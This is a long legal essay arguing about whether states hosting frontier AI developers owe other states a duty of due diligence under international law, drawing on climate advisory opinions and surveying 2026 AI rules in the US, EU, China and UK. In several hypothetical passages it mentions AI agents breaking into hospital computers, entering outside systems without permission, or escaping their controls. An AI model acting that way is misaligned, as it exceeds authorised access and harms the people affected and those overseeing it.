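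Some critics, including the legal scholar McGinnis, add that the benefits of AI are certain while the risks are speculative, so regulation should wait until regulators know more. McGinnis draws on Cass Sunstein's well-known attack on the precautionary principle. But Druzin and colleagues make the good point that Sunstein himself accepts precaution where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. In such cases he asks regulators to choose the cheapest effective measures rather than to prove that benefits exceed costs. This makes it reasonable for a government to regulate AI, but it does not establish that the law obliges it to. WTO decisions that let governments act on a respected minority opinion do not establish this either, since they only permit action.

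Druzin and colleagues present no evidence comparable to the IPCC summaries, which governments had approved before the climate cases reached the courts. A minister's speech helps D prove knowledge because it shows that his government had heard of the danger, but it does not establish that the danger is real.

AI law may be closer to where climate law stood in 1991. That year, Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador, told negotiators that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof, adding, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The science was less settled then, and the International Court of Justice did not uphold a duty until more than three decades later. Since the court did not say when the duty began to bind, D cannot tell from its opinion whether evidence as thin as that of 1991 would have been enough.

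D could make its case easier to prove by alleging a smaller danger than extinction, the claim on which experts disagree most. It could allege, for example, that a capable agent might break into a hospital's computers, and support this with tests and records of what agents have actually done. A documented case of a developer's agent entering an outside system without permission would carry more weight with a judge than another survey, because it is evidence of behaviour. D would still have to show that the harm could be significant. Under the International Law Commission's standard, the harm must be more than "detectable" and have a real detrimental effect, objectively measurable, on such things as health, industry or property.

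A host state also cannot excuse itself by failing to investigate. The Commission judged risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, even if the people running the activity were unaware of it, and it extended the duty to identifying which activities are risky. The International Court of Justice similarly requires states to seek the scientific information they need, within their capabilities. State A abolished tests that were a way to learn whether its developers' models were dangerous, so it would be unwise to plead ignorance.

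D would carry the burden of proof throughout. Druzin and colleagues suggest requiring developers to prove that their products are safe before selling them, but they acknowledge that this reversal lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the court held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the river treaty at issue.

### Additive harm and race pressure

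Climate damage depends on total emissions, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect in the atmosphere whichever country emits it. AI harm may not accumulate in this way. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, distinguishes abrupt catastrophes, such as a cyberattack or a military system that escalates a conflict, from harms that build up gradually, such as the cultural and informational effects of large-scale AI use. The gradual harms resemble climate change, but an abrupt catastrophe might come from a single system. Rival firms would then have contributed only by giving its developer a reason to hurry.

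A hypothetical calculation shows how the two cases are alike and how they differ. Suppose states A, B and C each host one developer, and each developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If A repeals its testing rule and its developer's chance rises to 4%, the total probability rises to about 7.8%. If the developers in B and C then cut their own testing to keep pace and their chances also double, the total reaches about 11.5%.

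Before anything goes wrong, the risk from several developers does accumulate, and D could call the 11.5% a "general risk of significant harm", the International Court of Justice's phrase for what gives rise to the climate duty. D hardly needs that argument, because a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe is surely a significant risk by itself. Each host state would therefore owe a duty over its own developer under the ordinary rule for single sources, provided that the rule covers AI. D needs the court's reasoning about combined effects only for the last step, the rise from 7.8% to 11.5%, if it wants to hold A to account for risks that the other developers took.

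D could quote the court's words about the effects of activities "in interaction with other activities", because a race is an interaction. When A drops its testing rule, a developer in B must choose between testing and keeping its customers, and A's officials could have predicted that it would keep its customers.

One objection is that emissions combine without any further decision, while competitive pressure causes harm only if someone gives in to it. B's government could have enforced its own rules, and its developer could have tested anyway. The pressure is also difficult to measure, and the argument covers far too much. A state that subsidises its chip industry or cuts corporate taxes also puts pressure on foreign competitors, and few governments would accept a duty to prevent every careless thing those competitors do in response. The court's words can perhaps be read as D reads them,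 but the judges were describing gases that mix in one atmosphere, and extending their words to competitive pressure would create a new rule.

In version 1 of the invented case, where one system built in B caused the loss, D should therefore treat B as an ordinary source state. D can complain that B did not enforce its rules without relying on the climate opinions' reasoning about accumulation. A and C may have broken the duty over their own developers, since on Brunnée's reading a state can do so without causing harm, but those developers did not build the system that caused D's loss. The comparison with climate fails most clearly here, because an emitter that pollutes carelessly adds to the warming, while a developer that skips its tests may, by luck, cause no harm. Only race pressure connects A and C to D's loss, and whether the law can treat that pressure as a cause is a separate question.

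Version 2, in which the loss comes from the interaction of many firms' agents, is much closer to the climate cases. If the agents' combined activity overloaded D's electricity grid, their contributions would combine in one place. Each government might argue that its own firms were harmless, but this is the same argument as that of the states around the lake, and it should fail for the same reason. D would still need one of the wider rules, because the grid is not part of the environment. Physical damage to the equipment would help D satisfy the Commission's articles.

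The harm is harder to foresee in version 2. Testing each agent separately might not reveal the danger, which would come from how thousands of them respond to one another. The International Law Commission accepted that an activity that ends in harm does not count in law as risky if no properly informed observer could have been aware of the risk at the time. If researchers had already described such failures, or a smaller one had occurred, A, B and C should have been studying the combined effect. If nobody could have known, they owed D nothing over this accident, but they could not claim that a later one was unforeseeable.

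## What each state must do about the firms it hosts

The systems that harmed D belonged to private firms, so A, B and C will probably reply that D is suing the wrong parties. Some participants in the climate proceedings made the same argument about private emitters, and the International Court of Justice rejected it in paragraph 428. States have a duty to regulate the private actors under their jurisdiction. A state that neglects this duty is responsible for its own neglect, so D does not need to show that the firm acted for the state.

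### The state's own failure

When a legislature repeals a testing rule or a ministry never sends out its inspectors, that counts as the state's own conduct, because both are organs of the state. If D had to rely on the firm's conduct instead, it would need evidence that the government had instructed or controlled the firm, and it is unlikely to find such evidence for an ordinary commercial developer.

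One of the two precedents the court cited for this is its 1980 judgment on the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran. The court did not treat the militants who first stormed the embassy as agents of Iran, but it still held Iran responsible because Iran had a duty to protect the embassy and its authorities did nothing.

Private ownership may even strengthen the case for a duty to regulate. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) called due diligence "particularly relevant" where private persons carry out most of the activity (paragraph 236 of its opinion, reproduced in ClientEarth's *Advisory Opinion on Climate Change Delivered by the International Tribunal*, 2024). A duty that excluded work done by companies would cover very little of the modern economy.

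The tribunal would not hold a diligent state responsible for what private polluters do. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment* adds that a state with no system for regulating those polluters may, conversely, be accountable for the resulting pollution. That is right about whether the state breached its duty, but to recover any money, D would still have to prove that the breach caused its harm.

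D also cannot plead due diligence as a separate obligation. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) explains that the court held it to be a standard for judging how well a state performs some other obligation, though several participants had treated it as a free-standing norm. The court worked out its list of elements for the environmental duty, so a judge applying one of the wider rules that D needs could borrow from the list but would not have to adopt all of it.

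### The elements of due diligence

In paragraphs 280 to 300, the court set out the factors that determine what due diligence requires in a given case. The most basic is a working system of regulation, with laws, procedures and enforcement. For climate change, the court added in paragraph 282 that the rules must aim at the deep and rapid emissions cuts that prevention requires, cover public and private operators, and come with effective monitoring. A government could not meet this standard with a law on another aspect of the industry. By analogy, a law that makes chatbots identify themselves as machines does nothing about an agent that breaks into hospital computers.

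Under Article 204 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, as the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied it, states must keep activities under continuing surveillance after permitting them. Article 205 requires states to publish the results or pass them on. A similar duty for AI would be quite demanding, because developers update their models after release and customers connect them to new tools.

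Besides seeking information about a risk, a state may have to do more as scientific and technical knowledge improves. Under paragraph 286, the court expects states to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk, though cost may be a crucial factor. For example, if developers can cheaply run an untested agent on computers with no internet connection, a host state that lets them skip this precaution would find its decision harder to justify than one that declined to order an expensive and unproven safeguard.

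A government must also take current international standards into account, including non-binding ones. *Doing the Utmost* takes a narrower view of the decisions that parties to the climate treaties make at their annual conferences, counting them towards due diligence only once they have become custom. That seems to conflate two paragraphs of the opinion. In paragraph 287, the court said that relevant standards may come from non-binding norms, including some conference decisions and recommended technical practices. It discussed custom only in paragraph 288, where it described a further use for the same decisions.

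The difference matters for AI because nearly all international AI standards are non-binding. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the European Union and other governments agreed that developers of the most powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring their safety, including through testing. On the wider reading, D could use the declaration as evidence of what a careful host state would require, but on the narrower one it would first have to prove that the declaration reflects customary international law, which would be very hard.

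In paragraph 314, the court said that a state's full, good-faith compliance with the climate treaties suggests that it substantially complies with its customary duties too. A state outside the treaties that does not co-operate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies meet those duties. Governments have agreed no comparable treaty for frontier AI, so a host state cannot use treaty compliance as evidence that it has met its customary duties.

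The standard also includes precaution and advance assessment of risks. The court treated environmental impact assessment as one form of a general duty on states to assess environmental risks. Each state decides what an assessment contains, but it must suit the character of the risk. Training a new frontier model would probably be significant enough to need its own assessment. Timing is the harder question, because an agent can do damage during a developer's own tests, so an assessment just before public release may come too late.

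Finally, a state must sometimes notify other states and consult them in good faith. The court said in paragraph 299 that this is particularly warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts against the harm, such as a change of policy on fossil fuel resources. A government that abolishes its AI safety testing while others keep theirs is making a similar change. The procedural steps are also obligations in their own right, so a state with good safety rules can still be in breach if it fails to notify other states.

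A court decides objectively whether a state has met these requirements. The tribunal said in paragraph 257 that due diligence does not depend largely on a state's discretion. State A therefore cannot defend itself by showing that its ministers sincerely believed the market would keep developers careful.

### How strict "stringent" is

The tribunal called the standard of due diligence for marine pollution from emissions "stringent" because of the high risks of serious and irreversible harm, but it did not define the word. Cheigh (2024), in *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, argues that this gap will matter as soon as anyone brings a claim, and proposes filling it from the precautionary approach and the International Law Commission's prevention articles. EJIL: Talk!'s *"Stringent Due Diligence", Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate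 Vulnerable States* calls the standard "nebulous" and objects that the tribunal never settled whether the judgment of the IPCC, the treaty bodies or a later court should prevail on precaution.

Much of this criticism is fair, but the tribunal did give some guidance. In paragraph 399 it called the required measures "as far-reaching and efficacious as possible". That is still vague, but it rules out a government choosing a weak measure when it could have managed a stronger one. The tribunal also told states to take particular account of the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and the timetable for reaching it, so a judge can at least ask whether a policy is consistent with them.

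A judge in an AI case would have no such number. The standard might not even be stringent, because the tribunal relied on scientific findings that the harm was both foreseeable and severe. D could probably show both for a hazard that developers had already seen in their own tests, but it should not count on doing so for human extinction.

### One duty, different demands

The standard also depends on what each state can do. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all states share a duty, but what it requires varies with their contribution, capability and circumstances. The tribunal said in paragraph 241 that a state with greater capabilities and sufficient resources must do more than one "not so well placed". The International Court of Justice reached the same conclusion in paragraphs 290 to 292 from the words "all the means at its disposal", since a rich state has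 more means.

The court looks at each state's circumstances rather than setting one fixed standard for developed states and another for developing states, and the standard rises as a state grows richer. If a state lacks the resources to obtain scientific information or act on it properly, its failure to take preventive measures may not amount to a lack of diligence. But limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption, and even a poor state must do what it can.

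D could make this argument without relying on a principle from climate law. The court quoted the International Law Commission's remark that, under general international law, the care expected of a state with a well-developed economy and highly evolved institutions differs from that expected of less well-placed states. Whether differences in capability should also affect how much compensation each state pays is a separate question.

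Critics complain that governments cannot plan around such a principle. Matthias Petel, in Verfassungsblog's *Cooperation Without Justice* (2025), calls it "differentiation without quantification". The court said that developed states must do more but not how much more, and it declined to choose a method for dividing the remaining carbon budget.

A country's fair share depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. Suppose two countries may emit another 100 tonnes between them, and the first has 80% of their combined population but produced 30% of their past emissions. The first country receives 80 tonnes if every person gets an equal allowance, but 30 if allowances are proportional to past emissions. Each government can therefore choose the method that gives it the larger allowance and claim to be doing its fair share.

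Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility* adds that the court acknowledged historical responsibility but gave more practical weight to what states can do now. On this view, the opinion helps those who want faster emissions cuts more than it helps poor countries that want the largest past emitters to pay.

The complaint has less force for AI. Host states have no shared allowance to divide, and few of them could blame today's danger on a long history of model training by others. A judge would mostly ask whether a government required a test, read the results and acted on them. The court's guidance doesn't settle how thorough the test had to be, which is a matter of degree, but a state that required no tests could not use that vagueness as a defence.

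### Why damage does not prove a breach

D cannot prove that the host states were careless just by showing the judge its losses. Argentina tried something similar in *Pulp Mills*, after Uruguay had authorised a large mill on the river between them. Phosphorus in the river exceeded the limit in Uruguay's own water quality regulations, and in February 2009 there was a bloom of algae, which phosphorus encourages. The International Court of Justice (2010) nevertheless found that Uruguay had not broken its duty to prevent pollution.

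The river received about 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus a year from all sources, and Uruguay put the mill's share at about 15 tonnes, less than a tenth of one per cent. Argentina did not dispute the figures. The mill's waste water contained an average of 0.59 milligrams of phosphorus per litre in 2008, below the legal limit of 5. The river was already high in phosphorus before the mill opened, and the court was not satisfied that the mill had caused the bloom.

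Uruguay could also show that it had acted on the phosphorus problem. Its environmental agency had identified the problem before the mill received its first permit, and accepted the discharge only if the operator compensated for any increase above the standard. It also monitored the water at 16 sites, independently of the operator. The operator later agreed with the state water company to treat a nearby town's sewage, which would remove phosphorus from another source. The court took this compensating action into account when it found no violation.

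The court confirmed in 2025 that an activity can engage the duty even if it is insignificant in isolation. A small host state would therefore be wrong to cite *Pulp Mills* as authority that minor contributions never count. In that case, the court relied on the mill's tiny share together with the condition of the river and Uruguay's remedial action.

The court ruled partly against Uruguay, holding that it had broken its procedural duties by authorising the works without first informing the joint river commission and notifying Argentina, as the river treaty required. Uruguay's careful regulation of the mill did not make up for this breach.

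### A checklist for a host state

No court has said what due diligence requires of a state that hosts frontier AI developers. The five measures below are an attempt to apply the elements of the climate standard to these states, and some follow from it more securely than others.

- Pre-release testing. The law obliges developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, and before any internal use that could affect outsiders, and to give the regulator the results. This follows from the duties to assess risks and to seek scientific information.
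- Incident reporting. A developer must tell the regulator promptly when a system escapes its controls or harms someone. A government can hardly monitor an activity if it learns about accidents from the newspapers.
- Audits. Someone independent of the developer checks that its safety measures exist and work. The opinion mentions monitoring rather than audits, but a regulator that only reads what companies send it would struggle to show adequate vigilance. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which gave its own climate opinion in 2025, expressly listed supervision of companies' due diligence among the relevant factors.
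- Powers to halt training. Officials can stop a dangerous training run, not just fine the developer afterwards. The courts required enforcement without specifying this power, so it is the most contestable item here. The best argument for it is that a fine does little to prevent irreversible harm.
- Notice to other states. The government warns states likely to suffer from a serious risk, and consults them before it makes a major change to its safety rules.

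A developer may take several of these measures voluntarily. This reduces the danger, and a government may reasonably consider it when deciding what to require. But the state still has the duty to regulate, and a developer's voluntary testing does not show what the state would do if the developer stopped.

### The rules in force in late 2026

In the United States, a 2023 presidential order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes individual American states as regulating without comprehensive federal legislation.

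The main proposal in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill and so is not a regulatory system. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred US states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These areas include two of the five checklist items. In November one of its sponsors published a revised outline that would let more protective state laws survive, but the full text was not yet public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

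On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is a weak defence for the United States because a developer that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty. It may be more useful to a claimant, because a government that has publicly endorsed external audits will find it hard to tell a judge that requiring them was impracticable.

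US state law is stronger than federal law, at least as written. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to a state office. It does not require an external audit or let officials stop a training run. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under international law, both acts count as conduct of the United States, because a state's organs include those of its territorial units.

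Federal action against state laws counts too. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and excluded states with "onerous" AI laws from certain broadband funds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of the federal attempts to override state laws had been made by statute. Colorado weakened its own AI law in May 2026, while suits against it by xAI and the Justice Department were pending, and the privacy group EPIC complained that many safety and testing requirements had been removed. If the federal government persuaded a court to strike down California's statute, it could not then cite that statute in its own defense.

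This may soon change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, though they think states may still move faster. A court would judge the United States on the rules in force at the time of the conduct. The United States could argue that it complies because state statutes, general liability law and voluntary testing together form a system, but a challenger could respond that the country with the greatest AI capability has no federal duty to test and that its federal government has spent a year trying to weaken existing rules.

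China regulates earlier in one respect. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, providers of services offered to the public that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In serious cases, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service. But the measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so they do not cover a dangerous system that is still in the laboratory. Many of the requirements also concern unlawful or politically unwelcome content, and testing for such content may reveal little about whether an agent can attack a power grid. Any dispute about Chinese compliance would probably depend on what the assessments test in practice.

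The European Union comes closest to meeting the checklist. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. Providers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and can have it restricted or withdrawn from the market, but that is not a power to stop training. The Commission has been able to fine these providers only since August 2026, so it has almost no enforcement record. If D brought a claim, the defendant would normally be a host state such as France, where the developer Mistral is based. That state would rely on the Union's system as its own means of regulation, and D would ask how often the system had been used.

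The United Kingdom relies more on expertise than on compulsion. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before release by agreement with developers. This gives ministers technical information that many governments lack, and is good evidence that the country is seeking scientific knowledge. But no British statute on frontier AI requires developers to submit models for testing, and the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) listed no such bill in September. Britain's position would look much worse once a developer refused a test, especially if ministers had known that they could not insist.

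None of the laws described here requires a government to warn foreign states before a developer it hosts releases a dangerous model. That is not a breach in itself, because a government can give such a warning without a statute, but all four would have the least evidence of compliance on this part of the checklist.

### Grading A, B and C

State B's failure is the easiest to prove because the standard expressly requires enforcement, and B does not enforce its safety rules. B might rely on the statute alone, so D should ask for inspection reports, staff numbers and penalties. Uruguay could show the court its own measurements of the river, but B would have no comparable evidence.

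State A's repeal of its testing rule is not automatically a breach, since a government may replace testing with something that works as well. If A did so, D would have to challenge the new system on its merits. If A replaced the rule with nothing, the old rule is evidence against A, because it shows that testing was possible and affordable. A also reduced its precautions while models were becoming more capable, although due diligence normally requires more care as the risk grows. If A told nobody about the repeal, D has a separate complaint about the failure to notify.

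State C is the hardest to judge. Its lack of resources lowers the standard it must meet, so a court would not expect it to build a testing institute. But C hosts a frontier developer, and some useful measures cost little. It could have required the developer to share its test results and report accidents, and asked better-equipped states for help in understanding them. C did none of this, so it has probably fallen short too, though by less than A or B. It would have a good defence against any complaint about a danger that only expensive research could have revealed.

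B's remaining explanation is competition, not a lack of resources. Its ministers may say that they knew how to enforce the rules, but that doing so would have driven their developers' customers to A, where nobody had to test.

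## Whether rivals' conduct excuses a state

Instead of citing lost customers, B's ministers could make the better argument that D would have faced much the same danger from A's systems even if B had enforced its rules. B's developers would have spent months on testing while A's carried on without it. If A's developers are also less careful than B's, enforcement in B might have given them the lead and left D worse off.

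The ministers claim that restraint by B would have been both futile and harmful. Courts have rejected the futility claim several times. They have had little reason to consider the claim that restraint would be harmful, which is much harder to answer.

Neither claim fits easily among the excuses that international law recognises. The International Law Commission's responsibility articles list six: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Other states' bad behaviour is not among them. Countermeasures come closest, since they let a state press a wrongdoer to comply by suspending an obligation, but only one it owes to that wrongdoer. If A is reckless, B may perhaps suspend an obligation it owes A, but it still owes D due diligence.

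To plead necessity, B would have to show that leaving its rules unenforced was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that this did not seriously impair an essential interest of D's. Hungary pleaded necessity after abandoning its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, but the International Court of Justice held in 1997 that fear of a possible peril was not enough. B's fear that A might one day have better AI would probably fail for the same reason, so its lawyers would do better to argue that B never broke its duty.

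### Efforts that would have failed anyway

The closest authority on whether futility excuses a state is the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*, which concerned the genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. The court did not attribute the killings to Serbia but found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent them.

In paragraph 430, the court held that even proof that a state's best efforts would not have prevented the genocide is irrelevant to whether the state broke the duty, because the duty is one of conduct. It added that the combined efforts of several states, each doing its part, might have succeeded where one state's efforts would not.

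That last point applies well to a race. If A, B and C had all enforced testing, none of their developers would have lost customers to untested rivals in the other two states. Each government's claim of futility is true only because the others also failed to enforce testing. A judge who accepted that claim from all three would excuse them for not doing what they could have done together.

The judgment has limits as a precedent. Gattini (2007), in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof*, notes that the court confined itself to the Genocide Convention and expressly declined to say whether states have a general obligation to prevent others from violating international norms. The duty it described was also unusually wide, since it depended on a state's capacity to influence events, including outside its territory. Gattini recalls that in 1993 Bosnia seriously considered suing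 other states, such as the United Kingdom, for failing to prevent the genocide. A host state could argue that the judges accepted such a demanding rule only because the crime was so grave.

The 2025 climate opinion weakens the argument that the genocide judgment's reasoning applies only to genocide. In paragraph 247, the court cited paragraph 430 of that judgment for the link between due diligence and a state's circumstances, so it evidently thinks at least part of paragraph 430 applies more widely. It did not cite the point about combined efforts there. But an obligation of conduct requires a state to make efforts even if they would fail, and the duty to prevent significant harm is also an obligation of conduct. Whether a state whose efforts would have failed must pay compensation is a separate question.

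### The "drop in the ocean"

Two climate judgments reach the same result through human rights law. In one, Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for doing too little about its emissions. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut them by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had argued that Dutch emissions were a very small share of the world's total. The court answered that each country is responsible for its own part. It reasoned that if one country could avoid responsibility by pointing to other countries or to its own small share, every country could, and that rejecting this excuse gives the best chance that all of them will contribute. It added that no reduction is negligible, because each one leaves more of the remaining carbon budget.

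In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of older Swiss women won a case against Switzerland over its climate policy at the European Court of Human Rights. The court held that what a state must do depends on its own capabilities, not on what other states do or fail to do. It also rejected the "drop in the ocean" argument. It was enough that reasonable measures the authorities failed to take could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm, and the association did not have to prove that a better Swiss policy would have changed the outcome.

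Neither judgment binds a state such as the United States or China, and a national court's reading of human rights law carries only modest weight internationally. But three courts applying different rules have refused to excuse a state on the ground that its own efforts would not be enough. B should therefore expect to lose if its only defence is that enforcement would have made no difference.

### Restraint that makes matters worse

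B also claims that enforcement would have increased the danger. Climate cases offer little guidance on this claim because a cut in emissions almost always reduces the harm a little. The exception is leakage, where a cut in one country leads to more emissions in another. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch government argued that cuts under the European Union's emissions trading system would only free allowances for other countries. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected this in 2018, finding no good reason to assume that the others would use them all. Leakage also tends to cancel only part of a cut, whereas restraint in a race could, at least in theory, do more harm than good.

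Suppose that developers in states A and B are racing to build a very powerful system, and only the first to finish can cause a catastrophe. B's developer has a 70% chance of finishing first, and its untested system would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A's developer is more careless. It has a 30% chance of finishing first, and its system would have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6%, or 3.2%.

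Testing would halve the danger from B's system to 1%, but it would take time. If B's chance of finishing first drops to 60%, the total danger falls to 3.0% and testing is worthwhile. If that chance drops to 50%, the total rises to 3.5%. Testing lowers the total only if B's chance of finishing first stays above 56%.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that only the winner matters. If each developer's system adds its own risk, and A's would be just as dangerous in second place, then testing in B lowers the total risk even if B loses the lead. This second assumption seems to better fit the accidents that agents have caused so far, since an agent can break into a hospital's computers without being the most capable in the world.

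Where the assumption does hold, B has a real defence. Due diligence requires a state to use the means reasonably available to prevent harm, and a measure that makes harm more likely is not a means of preventing it. Similarly, under paragraph 430 of the genocide judgment, a state is responsible for omitting measures that might have contributed to prevention, and the "real prospect" test in *KlimaSeniorinnen* has the same limit. None of these courts had to consider a measure that might increase the risk of harm, but I doubt any of them would require one.

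The defence works only for a host state that is more careful than its rivals. A cannot invoke it because it repealed its testing rule, and B would struggle to because it never enforced its own rules. A government that drops its precautions to stay ahead also gives up the greater care that was the reason to prefer that it win.

The defence also depends on which measure D says B should have taken. A long halt to training might well make a developer lose its lead. A duty to report accidents would hardly slow it down, nor would an inspector who checks that it ran the tests it had promised. B would have to make the argument separately for each measure, with some evidence of how long the measure would have delayed the developer and how careful the foreign rival was. Studies that officials wrote before they decided would be stronger evidence than an expert's report commissioned for the trial.

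Competition between a state's own developers does not excuse the state, because it can apply one rule to all of them. This matters for the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete mostly with one another.

### The duty to co-operate

A government that believes it cannot safely slow down alone has a very good reason to seek an agreement, and under the climate opinion it also has an obligation to try. The International Court of Justice linked the duty to co-operate to the duty to prevent harm because "unco-ordinated individual efforts by States may not lead to a meaningful result" (paragraph 141, quoted in Petel).

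In paragraphs 301 to 308, the court explained what the duty to co-operate requires. States do not have to conclude a treaty, but they must make sustained, good-faith efforts to find appropriate forms of collective action. Even after signing and carrying out a treaty, they must keep assessing whether their existing arrangements still serve their purpose and whether they need further ones. Co-operation is "not a matter of choice", so although states have some discretion over how to regulate emissions, they cannot use it as an excuse for not co-operating or present their efforts as purely voluntary.

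Good faith requires little of a state, but it does rule out some conduct. In its 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf, the court said that negotiations must be meaningful, and that they are not when a party insists on its own position without contemplating any change to it. A state can therefore refuse a bad deal, but it would find it harder to show good faith if it refused to discuss any limit, or attended meetings only so that it could say it had attended.

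The court said in paragraph 304 that states must take account of other states' situation when they interpret and fulfil their own duties, and must co-operate with them as far as possible. B could cite this to show that A's conduct is legally relevant. But B would then have to explain, under the same paragraph, what it had done about A, including whether its ministers had asked A to restore the testing rule or offered to enforce their own rules if A did.

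For AI, the weak point is again the source of the duty. As Petel describes, the court traced the duty to co-operate to the UN Charter, the Stockholm and Rio environmental declarations, and consistent state environmental practice. Only the Charter is worded generally enough to cover AI, but it lists co-operation in solving international problems as a purpose of the United Nations. The International Law Commission's prevention articles require the states concerned to co-operate in good faith in preventing harm, but they too are restricted to physical consequences. It is safer for D to argue that failing to consult rivals is evidence of poor diligence than to claim a breach of a separate customary duty to co-operate on AI.

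### How a shared goal becomes a national duty

The duty to co-operate is easier to enforce once states have agreed what they are trying to achieve. Parties to the Paris Agreement share a temperature goal, which the court read as limiting warming to 1.5°C, but each writes its own national plan. In paragraphs 245 to 249, the court rejected some participants' argument that a government could put whatever it liked in its plan. Each party must exercise due diligence so that the parties' plans, "when taken together", can achieve the goal, and its own plan must represent its highest possible ambition.

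The court judged each party on its own effort and required it to aim at a sufficient total, so a party can be in breach even though no government controls the total. In 2023 the parties' first joint review of progress recognised that holding warming to 1.5°C requires a 43% cut in global emissions by 2030, compared with 2019, and found that the parties were not yet on track. Although the review did not identify which plans are too weak, every government now knows that the total is insufficient, so one that repeats its old plan needs to explain why it could do no better. Parties must also publish information on why they consider their plans fair and ambitious. The court reasoned that such transparency rules would be meaningless if a party had complete freedom over what its plan contained.

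Under paragraph 305, states also have a duty to co-operate to achieve concrete emission targets or a method for working out each state's contribution. A government therefore cannot excuse itself just by saying that its share has not been set.

Governments have not agreed on a comparable goal for AI, so a judge has no standard for deciding whether the host states' rules, taken together, are sufficient.

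Host states could fill part of the gap by agreeing to limit the number of operations a developer may use to train a model until those states agree on safeguards. The European Union and the sponsors of the American FRONTIER Act already use operation counts to decide which models to regulate, so governments have some experience with this measure. A limit is also fairly easy to monitor as long as the largest training runs need enormous data centres. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more dangerous models, and governments would have to negotiate a lower one from time to time.

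States could instead limit capabilities directly. They could agree, for example, that no developer may release a system that can break into well-defended networks unaided until the system passes an agreed set of safety tests. Such a limit would track the danger more closely than an operation count does. But it would depend entirely on the tests, and a government that wanted its developers to win might accept weak tests or dispute a rival's results.

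Both ideas differ from the temperature goal, which concerns a total that everyone contributes to. With a ceiling on each training run, a state would know what it must prevent, so a court would not need to determine a fair share. A maximum yearly risk of catastrophe from all developers combined would be a closer equivalent, but nobody can measure that risk well enough to divide it up.

An agreed limit would also change the legal position of a state whose rivals cheat. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may suspend a treaty for itself if one party's serious breach radically changes every other party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a treaty restraining an AI race would be rather similar. A rival's breach could therefore excuse B from the treaty limit, but not from the customary duty. Negotiators would need reliable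 inspection, or the first credible accusation of cheating might end the treaty.

Some governments may prefer to have no agreed goal for AI. The climate lawyers Daniel Bodansky and Susan Biniaz worry that the 2025 opinion could discourage climate diplomacy. In *Rising to the Occasion*, Lang and Koecke doubt that this is a reason for courts to stay out, and think that embedding the rather weak Paris Agreement in customary law may strengthen it. They may be right about climate, where governments have already signed. But government legal advisers will have noticed how heavily the court relied on the words "when taken together", and on AI a government can still avoid being held to a goal by agreeing to nothing.

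### Diplomacy in 2026

Whether host states are co-operating depends mostly on the United States and China. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promised a further exchange by November, while the Chinese government called it AI and said the exchange would take place in November. Neither quoted passage limits what developers may build.

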